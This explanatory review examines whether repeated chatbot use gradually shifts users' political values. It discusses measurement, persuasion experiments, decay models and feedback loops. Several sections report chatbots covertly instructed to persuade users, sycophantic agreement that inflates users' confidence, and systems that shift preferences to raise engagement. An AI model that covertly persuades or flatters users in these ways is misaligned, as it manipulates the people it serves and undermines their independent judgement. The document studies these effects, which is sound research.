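# Measuring slow, cumulative shifts in political values from repeated chatbot conversations

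## What a slow shift in political values is

Many people use the same AI chatbot for months, for recipes, spreadsheets and occasionally something related to politics. Researchers have shown in experiments that a single conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade can change a person's mind about a policy. They know much less about whether a political lean in a chatbot's answers, too slight to matter in one conversation, could gradually change what a user wants from government over hundreds of conversations. Such a change would probably be small in any given month, and much else would be happening in the user's life at the same time.

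Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper, starts using a chatbot in January and consults it every day, mostly about work but sometimes about her rent, her mother's health insurance or the news. That month she tells a pollster that health insurance is best left to private companies and that she is a not very strong Republican. In December she prefers a government insurance plan and calls herself an independent. These answers alone cannot show that the chatbot changed her politics, because something else may have, such as her mother's premiums doubling in June. It is also unclear whether she has a new opinion on one policy or a different view of what governments are for.

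### What could have changed

A political attitude is a person's position on a particular policy, party or candidate, such as Ruth's view of health insurance. A political value is a general commitment, such as to equality or limited government, that shapes many attitudes. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value in 1973 as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of affairs, is preferable to its opposite. In *Structure and Consistency in Public Opinion*, Feldman (1988) used such core beliefs to partly explain people's positions on current issues.

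Party identity is a person's sense of being a Democrat, a Republican or neither. People can keep that identity after voting for the other party, so surveys need to ask about vote choice separately. Attitude strength covers both how sure people are of a view and how far from the middle it lies.

Each of these has an established survey measure. The table uses wording from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, as reproduced in the appendix to *Value Extremity Contributes to Affective Polarization in the U.S.* and in the ANES (2024) pilot questionnaire.

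| What might change | Measure | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Political value | Egalitarianism battery, five-point agreement scale | "We have gone too far pushing equal rights in this country" |
| Political attitude | Seven-point issue scale | Health insurance, from 1 (government plan) to 7 (private plan) |
| Party identity | Party identification question | Democrat, Republican or independent; party members then choose "strong" or "not very strong" |
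| Feeling toward a party | Feeling thermometer | A rating of the Republican Party from cold (0) to warm (97 in the coded data) |
| Vote choice | Candidate question | Two named candidates: "who would you vote for?" |
| Confidence | Follow-up to vote choice | Certain, or "could you still change your mind?" |
| Extremity | Distance from the scale's midpoint | An answer of 7 on a seven-point scale lies 3 points out |

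The value items look vaguer than the others by design. *Core political values and the long-term shaping of partisanship* (Evans and Neundorf, 2018) uses a British scale of six statements, including "There is one law for the rich and one for the poor". The scale's designers avoided topical policies so that interviewers could put the same statements to people many years apart. A study of slow change needs statements that can be reused this way. It also needs several items per value, because a person's answer to any single statement varies between interviews for reasons unrelated to politics, and that variation would hide a small real change.

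Studies disagree on whether values are more stable than party identity, as theory predicts. Evans and Neundorf followed 7,582 people in England between 1991 and 2007 and found values about twice as stable as party identity. Values also predicted later changes of party, with almost no influence in the other direction. *Party identification and core political values* (Goren, 2005) used a US panel interviewed in 1992, 1994 and 1996, and found party identity more stable than commitments to equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. Evans and Neundorf suggest that partisanship may have a stronger hold in the United States. The two studies also differ in length and in how they measured values, which may partly explain the contrast. Whatever the explanation, researchers working with American users should not assume that values will be the last to change.

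A change in values would matter more than a change in one attitude because it would affect other attitudes too. In *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, Vishwanath (2025) analysed six US panel surveys from 1992 to 2020 and found that people's values drove later changes in their policy attitudes, with effects at least as large as those of partisanship or ideology. The pattern held for policies new to public debate, such as welfare reform in the 1990s and transgender policy in the 2010s. If Ruth's year of chatbot conversations had changed her commitment to equality, it might affect her answer to a question that nobody has yet asked her.

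Some papers in this field have titles that refer to values when the studies measured judgements about particular cases. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had been instructed to shift their ratings. Where the chatbot urged leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. This is a lasting change in judgements about the cases discussed, but it is weak evidence of a change in values. The chatbot pushed ratings above the midpoint down and ratings below it up, often in the same person, so there was no general principle that could have shifted in one direction.

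### What would have happened anyway

Drift here means the difference between Ruth's answers in December and the answers she would have given in December had she never used the chatbot. Her answers can change a lot between January and December even when drift is zero. Whole electorates also change over the years. According to the appendix to *Value Extremity*, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on a scale combining equality and moral traditionalism more than doubled between 1988 and 2016, from 0.40 to 0.89 points, before any of today's chatbots existed.

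Nobody can observe how Ruth's values would have changed without the chatbot. Researchers therefore randomly assign a large number of people to different chatbots or to none. This spreads the influence of rising premiums, election news and changeable temperaments about evenly across the groups. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the chatbot caused the difference. This method measures the average effect on a group, so it can't show whether Ruth herself was among those who moved.

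*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. The comparison group used the same chatbot without the instruction to persuade. After eight weeks, the two groups differed by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot had argued.

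A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers in a group. Dividing an effect by the SD makes results from a five-point scale comparable with results from a hundred-point one. Here one SD was roughly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the effect of 0.034 SD was about 0.05 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a person in the exact middle who moves that far passes about one person in a hundred. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the same researchers tested for contrast, moved people by 0.36 SD, enough for the person in the middle to pass about fourteen in a hundred.

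The 95% confidence interval around the smaller figure ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Such an interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. The result is therefore compatible with practically no influence or with twice the reported amount.

The figure is an intent-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone assigned to the persuading chatbot, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Comparing only the people who heard the arguments with the whole of the other group would undo the balance created by random assignment, because those people presumably talk more about jobs and money. The intent-to-treat effect also estimates what happens to a population when a company switches on such an instruction.

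The effects an experiment can detect depend on its comparison group. Everyone in the study by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot, so any tilt already present in the ordinary version reached both groups and cancelled out. The experiment isolates the effect of a hidden instruction on attitudes to one policy. To learn whether ordinary use had shifted Ruth's views, researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. A research proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, sketches such a design, with 600 to 900 adults over six months and one group given no access to the chatbot under study. It also notes that people in that group may use some other AI tool on their own. That would make the two groups more alike, so the measured difference would understate the true one.

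### Four routes to a changed mind

The most obvious route is open argument. Ruth asks whether her city should cap rents, and the chatbot makes a case that convinces her. She knows the subject is political and can argue back. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 SD in their overt conversation, which shows how strong this route can be, but conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues make up only about 6% of US use of Claude.

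Users can encounter slant just by asking ordinary factual questions. Suppose Ruth asks what happened in a famous strike and gets a summary in which every sentence is true and the workers' grievances come first. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation with 1,912 people in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Some read Wikipedia's account of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968; others read accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour a side. Those who read the GPT-4o summaries gave answers on related issues that were 0.14 standard deviations more liberal. Because the comparison was with Wikipedia, this figure doesn't show how far either source is from neutral. Karell told AlphaGalileo, in *AI's hidden bias*, that such modest effects "could compound" in people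 who often use chatbots for facts. The study did not test that hypothesis, since each participant took part in only one session.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 participants saw mock search results on disputed health topics with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or, as a control, no AI text. Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favorable and summaries of harms made them less favorable, each by about a quarter of an SD. Summaries of harms also lowered support for related policies by 0.23 SD, but summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on that support.

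A chatbot can also change people by agreeing with them. Ruth suspects that landlords are to blame for her rent and asks whether she is right; the chatbot confirms it and offers three examples. The name for this tendency to agree or flatter is sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) sets out why it would work even on a careful reasoner. Call Ruth's hypothesis *h\** and a rival explanation *h*. By Bayes' rule, each example *d* should multiply the odds she gives to *h\** over *h* by

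*p*(*d* | *h\**) / *p*(*d* | *h*),

that is, by how much better her hypothesis predicts the example than the rival does. This is sound when the examples come from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot in effect draws them from *p*(*d* | *h\**), the examples one would expect to see if Ruth were right. The ratio then favours her hypothesis on average whether or not it is true, and she grows more certain without getting any closer to the facts. In the accompanying experiment people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, and an unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one under instructions to supply confirming evidence. A number puzzle carries no party loyalties, so it demonstrates the mechanism and leaves the size of any political effect open.

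The last route is the choice of topics and sources. Ruth asks for the morning's news and gets two stories about crime and none about wages, or two stories from the same newspaper. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names attached, and told them to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, and instructions to ignore the source made little difference. Most of the models were small, and the larger ones had stronger preferences. The study measured what models select and does not show that their selections change readers' opinions.

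### When the average stands still

Argument and slant can push all users in one direction, which a comparison of group averages will detect. Agreement pushes each user toward the side they already favour, so a study that reports only the mean can miss this effect. Suppose 200 people answer the seven-point question on health insurance, with half choosing 3 and half choosing 5. The average is 4 and the SD is 1. After a year with agreeable chatbots, the first half choose 2 and the second half choose 6. The average is still 4, but the SD has doubled and the distance between the two halves has grown from two points to four.

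In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, AI summaries of benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 scale points and summaries of harms lowered them by 0.40. Anyone who pooled the two groups would have concluded that AI summaries have no effect, because the shifts cancel out.

One way to guard against this is to compare the spread of answers, or their average distance from the midpoint, between people with and without the chatbot. Another is to give each person's movement a sign. Velez and colleagues counted a change as positive when it went toward whichever side the chatbot had argued for. In a study of sycophancy, a change would be positive when it went further in the direction the person already leaned. Signed scores need a comparison group more than most measures do, because people who give an extreme answer in January often do so partly by chance and give a milder one in December. This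 retreat would hide some real hardening of views unless it could be measured in a group without the chatbot.

People can also become more certain of a position without changing it. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so asking users whether they have noticed a slant is a poor way to detect this kind of influence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, partly conflicts with these findings. Conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that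 the model could raise it, even when instructed to. In both studies, confidence fell when a chatbot challenged a person's view. It is still disputed whether a chatbot's agreement makes people more certain, which is the most relevant question for someone like Ruth, whose chatbot seldom has reason to contradict her.

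## How the effects of many conversations could add up or fade

Suppose that each week of using a chatbot moves Ruth very slightly toward supporting government health insurance. How far she moves in a year depends on how quickly each week's effect fades. Even tiny effects can add up to a large shift if they last for years, but they won't build up if they vanish within days, however many conversations she has.

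### A model of accumulation

The simplest model assumes that every week brings an equal push and that all pushes fade at the same rate:

*S*(*T*) = *d* × [*r*(0) + *r*(1) + … + *r*(*T* − 1)]

Here *S*(*T*) is the total shift after *T* weeks, in standard deviations. The weekly push, *d*, is the shift that one week's conversations have produced by the end of that week. The function *r*(*k*) is the share of a push that remains *k* weeks later, so *r*(0) is always 1. If researchers measure Ruth's views after three weeks, the latest push is intact, the one before it has faded for a week and the first has faded for two. The total shift is *d* × [1 + *r*(1) + *r*(2)].

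Suppose conversations push political values by 0.02 SD each week, and 40% of each push is left after four weeks. The 0.02 SD is invented, but the 40% is close to the 36% to 42% that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports one month after a single conversation. A single follow-up gives only one point on the decay curve, and very different curves can pass through that point. In Case A, each push keeps 79.5% of its remaining strength from one week to the next, so it fades almost to nothing within six months. In Case B, each push loses 15% of its original strength each week for four weeks, and the remaining 40% is permanent.

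| When researchers measure | Case A: fading continues | Case B: 40% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| After 8 weeks of use | 0.08 SD | 0.09 SD |
| After 52 weeks of use | 0.10 SD | 0.45 SD |
| 4 weeks after an 8-week exposure ends | 0.03 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 12 weeks after an 8-week exposure ends | under 0.01 SD | 0.06 SD |

In Case A the total levels off when the amount lost each week equals the amount gained. This ceiling is *d* / (1 − 0.795), or about 0.10 SD, and the total reaches more than four-fifths of it by week eight. Case B has no ceiling, because each week adds a permanent 0.008 SD. After a year its total is larger than the effect of the single openly persuasive conversation that Velez and colleagues tested.

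At eight weeks, however, the two cases differ by only 0.012 SD. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) was 0.018 SD, so even with more than 2,500 people the trial could not have distinguished the cases. If the weekly push was steady, the trial's estimate of 0.034 SD after eight weeks would become 0.04 SD after a year in Case A and 0.16 SD in Case B. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend, but each estimate was too imprecise to rule out a slow one, and the final survey took place just as the exposure ended.

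A follow-up after the conversations stop is more informative, because further exposure no longer hides the fading. Four weeks after they stop, the effect in Case B is twice that in Case A. After twelve weeks, the effect has almost disappeared in Case A and is unchanged in Case B. A short trial without such a follow-up can't distinguish an effect near its ceiling from one that will keep growing.

The true curve probably lies between Case A and Case B. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 14% of the effect of an AI conversation remained after a median of ten months, whereas practically none would remain under Case A and 40% would under Case B. If the effect falls to 40% at four weeks and then settles at 14%, the accumulated shift would be 0.08 SD after eight weeks of use and 0.21 SD after a year. These estimates are rough at best, because the two percentages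 come from different experiments and nobody knows whether the last 14% is permanent.

### What happens to a single argument

The model takes the weekly push as given. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller broke such influence into steps. He argued that people rarely hold fixed opinions on specific issues. They receive messages, accept some of them, and, when asked, put together an answer from whatever considerations come to mind most readily.

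People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at rejecting unwelcome ones. According to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that clash with their leanings only to the extent that they know enough to see the clash. A slanted chatbot may therefore reach mainly the users who are hardest to persuade. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so the average weekly effect in that trial combines many zeros with a few larger effects.

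The last step, in which people sample their own thoughts, affects how the effects of repeated arguments add up. Suppose Ruth has four considerations in mind about health insurance, three for private plans and one for a government plan. If each consideration for private plans scores +1 and each one for a government plan scores −1, her average is 0.5. One new argument for a government plan lowers it to 0.2. If she had started with twenty considerations in the same proportion, the same argument would have lowered it only to 0.43. An argument should therefore count for less on a subject she has already heard a lot about.

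The effect of rival messages also depends on whether people add up or average what they hear. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) modelled citizens who hear two opposing streams of communication. If people simply add up messages, news that reaches both groups in an experiment moves both equally and doesn't change the difference between them. If they average their considerations, the news also dilutes the chatbot's contribution. The chatbot's weekly effect would then be weaker during an election campaign than in a quiet year, and a trial run in one period would be a poor guide to the other.

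Zaller's account also suggests that some apparent accumulation may be only a recency effect. A chatbot that makes the same point every week may simply keep one consideration fresh in Ruth's mind. Her answers would look stable while she used it and drift back once she stopped. The results from Velez and colleagues hint at this. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income within a day of the final survey, 0.059 SD among those who had one in the last seven days, and smaller still in the full sample. Fading over days would produce this pattern, but so might differences between people who had openings at different times, because the researchers did not randomize the timing.

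Twenty years after his book, Zaller thought the core of the theory had held up but that he had overstated how far leaders can shape opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) gives hatred of taxes and fear of communism as examples of attitudes that politicians often leave alone even when they would like to change them. He also cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. Hundreds of chatbot conversations could likewise change what Ruth tells a pollster about insurance without changing her values or her vote.

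### Whether the pushes stay equal

The fiftieth conversation may not have the same effect as the first. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty studied how people respond to hearing the same persuasive message repeatedly. According to the summary *Repeated Messages*, unfavourable thoughts about the message first became less common with repetition and then more common. A few repetitions gave people time to see the force of the arguments. Further repetition made them bored or irritated, and they began to argue back. The number of arguments they could remember was almost unrelated to how far they changed their minds.

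By this account, the weekly push should grow at first and later shrink, and perhaps reverse. But Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe experiments by Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie in which people examined repeated messages less critically than new ones. One message opposed government controls on industrial pollution. If familiarity makes people less critical, repeating a weak argument could make it more persuasive, even though it would fail under scrutiny.

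Both sets of experiments repeated a message within a study, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply each time and can attach the same point to rent, wages or a news story. This variety should delay boredom and make the pattern harder for a user to spot. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, however, the third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but showed no sign of moving further. These numbers are too small to infer much about the effect of fifty conversations.

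If people come to trust a chatbot more over repeated conversations, it could influence them more in later ones. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had information about them. Those with a personalized chatbot were more reluctant to take advice at first, but much of that gap had closed by the fifth day. The study did not measure political persuasion, and its participants were seeking advice, whereas people who ask about a strike or a tax usually aren't.

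Velez and colleagues saw a similar rise in average trust, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over four weeks, before their chatbot began to persuade anyone. Users who trusted the chatbot at that stage later moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD among the rest, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. It is still plausible but unproven that a familiar chatbot is more persuasive than a new one.

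Users may also notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. People who had the persuading version in that trial rated it as slightly more biased than people with the ordinary version, and were slightly less inclined to go on using it. They sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to use it. Outside a study, some of them might have switched to another chatbot, which would have ended their exposure to the persuading version.

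Noticing an attempt at persuasion does not always protect people from it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told one group that a chatbot would promote certain products and labeled them "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% of that group chose a promoted product, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When the chatbot only listed such products first, 26.8% chose one. People may be more guarded about politics than about shopping, but a trial should still measure suspicion and attitude change separately.

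### What television research adds

Cultivation theory makes a strong claim about the cumulative effects of television. It grew out of a project that George Gerbner began at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1960s. The theory holds that television shapes people's picture of the world through patterns repeated across all its programmes over years, and that looking for the effect of any single programme will miss this influence. Crime was at least ten times as common in prime-time television as in real life, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* entry on the theory. Gerbner's group therefore expected heavy viewers to see the world as more dangerous than light viewers did.

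Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) reported in *Violence profile no. 11* that the relationship varied between groups. White Americans who watched more television were more mistrustful of other people than those who watched less, whereas non-white Americans who watched more were less mistrustful. The researchers called this convergence mainstreaming. They also found that people in high-crime areas were especially responsive to television's message of danger, which matched what they saw around them, and called this resonance. If either pattern occurred among chatbot users, the average would again hide much of the effect.

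Cultivation theory also suggests that a slow change in values might come from assumptions repeated across everyday answers. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for help with a budget, a difficult landlord and her mother's bills. Every answer might assume that people solve such problems by individual effort and never mention policy. No single reply would count as persuasion, but a thousand could affect her view of what governments are for. An experiment built around explicit political arguments would not detect this effect.

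The evidence for cultivation is limited. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, found that studies had always relied on viewers' own reports of how much they watched and had rarely questioned the same viewers repeatedly. A study that questions viewers only once may find that heavy viewers are more fearful, but it can't show whether television frightened them or fearful people stay at home and watch more. It also can't show how quickly an effect fades, because it doesn't follow viewers after they stop watching. The museum's entry describes the usual finding as a small but consistent difference between heavy and light viewers, with many successful and many failed replications. It adds that light viewers have also absorbed years of television, which would make the measured difference smaller than the full effect.

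Research on chatbots can avoid some of these problems. Companies can record exactly what each user read, and experimenters can assign people to different versions. But both groups will face the difficulty with light viewers once almost everyone has used a chatbot for years.

### When the chatbot changes too

In the model so far, the push is the same whatever happens to Ruth. Many chatbots store details about their users and tend to agree with them, so a change in her views may alter what she hears next. Case A can include this with one more number, *g*, the extra weekly push that the chatbot supplies for each unit by which she has already moved:

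next week's total = (0.795 + *g*) × this week's total + *d*

With *g* at 0.1, the ceiling rises from 0.10 to 0.19 SD, although the total after eight weeks is only 0.11 SD. If *g* reaches 0.205, the bracket equals 1 and there is no ceiling, and above that value the shift accelerates. If the chatbot responded to Ruth's shift by giving her more of the opposing case, *g* would be negative and her views would level off sooner. Nobody has measured *g* for political conversations.

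Research on recommender systems, the software that chooses posts or videos for a feed, shows how a system can shift its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who choose from a list of items and whose tastes then change in response to what they have seen. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more material exists for them, so a system trained to maximize engagement over a long period can increase it by moving users toward those tastes. In the simulation, such a system moved users' preferences to nearly the same point. A system that optimized only one step ahead had a weaker version of the same effect, so the effect doesn't depend on long-range optimization.

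Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate such shifts before releasing a system. They train a model on records of past use to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new system. They then measure drift as the difference between this prediction and a "natural" path, which they approximate by showing users random items. When they penalized a system for moving preferences away from that path, it still kept simulated users engaged. However, the researchers had written the rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed, and no such rules are available for real users. For chatbots, random answers would also be useless as a baseline. A more practical comparison would be a version that neither remembers users nor adapts to them.

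A chatbot can also adapt to all its users at once. Developers train new versions of a model partly on people's reactions to earlier ones, so a new version can learn opinions that earlier versions helped to spread. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) represents this with one chatbot and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity. Each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight λ₂ relative to their own, and the chatbot gives each person's belief a weight λ₁. People treat the chatbot's answers as independent evidence, but those answers partly reflect their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The next version of the chatbot then learns from the result. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, this loop amplifies itself and the whole group becomes confident of a false answer; otherwise, the group finds the truth.

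With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because the model leaves out independent fact-checking and conversations between people, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. In their analysis of real chat records, the range of concepts in users' messages narrowed after some new versions of GPT appeared but widened in other cases. A trial that keeps the same model for eight weeks would miss this loop, even if it captured how the chatbot adapted to each user through memory.

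If different political groups prefer different chatbots, user feedback could make the chatbots' political answers diverge. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two copies then chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. The researchers deliberately made the audiences more lopsided than any they claimed to find in the market, and they did not test whether the models' answers changed anyone's politics. In a smaller experiment with one model, drawing feedback from the whole population instead of separate audiences cut the disagreement from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. Developers may therefore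 be able to reduce this divergence by pooling feedback across users, although a model trained this way could still tailor its answers to a user once it knew their politics.

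## Experiments with one conversation and a later follow-up

Most of the evidence on how long a chatbot's influence lasts comes from experiments in which each person has one conversation and answers the same questions again some weeks later. These experiments measure two quantities that the accumulation model needs, the immediate effect of one conversation and the share of that effect left at one later date. Researchers usually instruct the chatbots to persuade, so the immediate effects are probably much larger than those of an ordinary answer about rent or a recipe.

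### The standard design

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is a very large study of this kind and follows the usual steps. Participants pass a short writing test, read a consent form stating that they may talk to an AI model, and give details such as their age. A computer randomly picks a political issue for each participant. They rate their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explain their view in their own words.

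Participants are then randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that argues for a set position, read a persuasive message, or join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again, explains any change, answers questions about the experience and reads a debriefing note about the study. In one of the three experiments, the researchers repeated the questions a month later.

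The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Suppose both groups start at 50. Right after the conversations, the chatbot group averages 60 and the control group 51, since people rarely answer identically twice. The immediate effect is 9 points. A month later, after some news on the subject, the averages are 57 and 54. The remaining effect is 3 points, so a third of the immediate effect persisted, even though the chatbot group is still 7 points above where it began.

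### The UK experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part; the published figure of 76,977 counts people once for each experiment they joined. The estimates of persistence cover only an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In conversations about ten selected issues, GPT-4o moved people by 8.80 points, and 3.17 points (36%) remained after a month. In conversations about a much wider set of issues, the effect fell from 8.99 to 3.75 points, so 42% remained. Dividing the 95% interval for each later effect by the immediate effect gives rough ranges of 24% to 48% in the first case and 32% to 51% in the second. The two results agree well, but they would fit a true share of 35% or 45% about equally well.

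Another group read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of having a conversation. Reading moved people by 6.05 points, clearly less than talking did, but 3.00 points remained a month later. By then, the conversation's initial advantage of about 3 points had almost disappeared, and chance alone would produce so large a drop only about 2% of the time. This matters because in everyday use people probably read a chatbot's answers more often than they debate them.

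The experiments mainly tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Telling the chatbot to use plenty of facts and evidence produced an immediate effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, presumably because its training had changed. The conversations identified by a statistical model as most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. The persistence estimates don't cover these comparisons. A larger immediate effect may lead to a larger lasting one, but talking also had a larger immediate effect than reading, and that difference had almost disappeared within a month.

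Personalization added only 0.43 points. However, the models had just an initial answer from each person, a short explanation and, in some versions, a few facts such as age and party. A chatbot that Ruth has consulted every day for a year could have much more information about her. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about how much long-term memory would add.

### Voters in three elections

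*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, participants first chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. They then had three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

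All participants in that experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the difference between the two groups combines a push toward Harris with a push toward Trump. The UK figures, by contrast, compare persuasion with no persuasion. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference in support for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

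The researchers recontacted the US participants more than a month later and estimated persistence in two ways. Their main method used each person's immediate change to predict their change at the follow-up. For candidate preference, the coefficient was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points right after the conversation would on average still be 3.4 points from where they started. The other method, also used in the UK study, compared the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. By that estimate, 26% of the initial effect remained, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

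The higher figure is less reliable than it looks. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, and every answer is a person's settled view plus some random error. Among people who first answer 50, those whose settled view is really 60 will tend to give a higher answer eight minutes later and a higher answer again after a month. The first change then predicts the second, although nobody has been persuaded. If the errors are independent and equally large each time, the coefficient will be

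*V* / (2*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of settled views and *E* the variance of the errors. This is close to one half when errors are small. In practice, people remember what they answered eight minutes ago, so the errors are not independent and the size of the bias is unknown. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, and they tested it on simulated data. Their simulated first and second answers contained no such errors, however, so the test could not have revealed this problem. The comparison of randomly assigned groups avoids it.

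The US follow-up comparison is very imprecise. At the follow-up, the effect on intention to vote for Harris was 2.97 points, almost as large as at the start, while the effect on intention to vote for Trump was 0.04 points. The 95% intervals run from 0.44 to 5.50 for Harris and from −2.55 to 2.64 for Trump, so both results are compatible with a third of the original effect remaining. They don't establish that one kind of persuasion lasts while the other vanishes. The US follow-up is consistent with the UK results but adds little precision.

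### Longer delays and newer models

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) followed 632 Americans for eighteen weeks, recruiting them through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. GPT-3.5 tried to persuade some of them that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, a policy that about 80% of economists but only 44% of the public support. Depending on the group, it appealed to the overall benefit, moral duty or emotion, or told a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view, so that they too spent time thinking about the subject.

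All four styles changed attitudes immediately, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only the story-based version still had a detectable effect, though the four styles combined still showed a change after eighteen weeks. The seven-week result doesn't show that the effects of stories last longest, because several of the other styles could have had lasting effects that the study was too small to find. The 449 people who answered at seven weeks were spread over five groups, or about 90 in each. When comparing two groups of that size, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of finding) is about 0.42 SD before any adjustment for baseline answers. The openly persuasive conversation tested by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.36 SD even immediately afterwards.

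Sheen also found that people who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered its argument made no difference. A user may therefore keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. Asking people what they recall of past conversations would be a poor substitute for measuring their attitudes.

The table compares these follow-ups with the small study of moral judgements by Teng and colleagues.

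| Experiment and outcome | Immediate effect | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: conversation, ten issues | 8.80 points out of 100 | 1 month | 3.17 points (36%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: conversation, wider set of issues | 8.99 points out of 100 | 1 month | 3.75 points (42%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: 200-word message | 6.05 points out of 100 | 1 month | 3.00 points (50%) |
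| Lin and colleagues: would vote for Harris | 3.06 percentage points | Over 1 month | 2.97 points (97%) |
| Lin and colleagues: would vote for Trump | 2.22 percentage points | Over 1 month | 0.04 points (2%) |
| Teng and colleagues: immorality ratings, chatbot urging leniency | 0.5 points on a nine-point scale | 2 weeks | 0.7 points (over 100%) |
| Sheen: attitude to kidney markets | Change under all four styles | 18 weeks | Change across the four styles combined |

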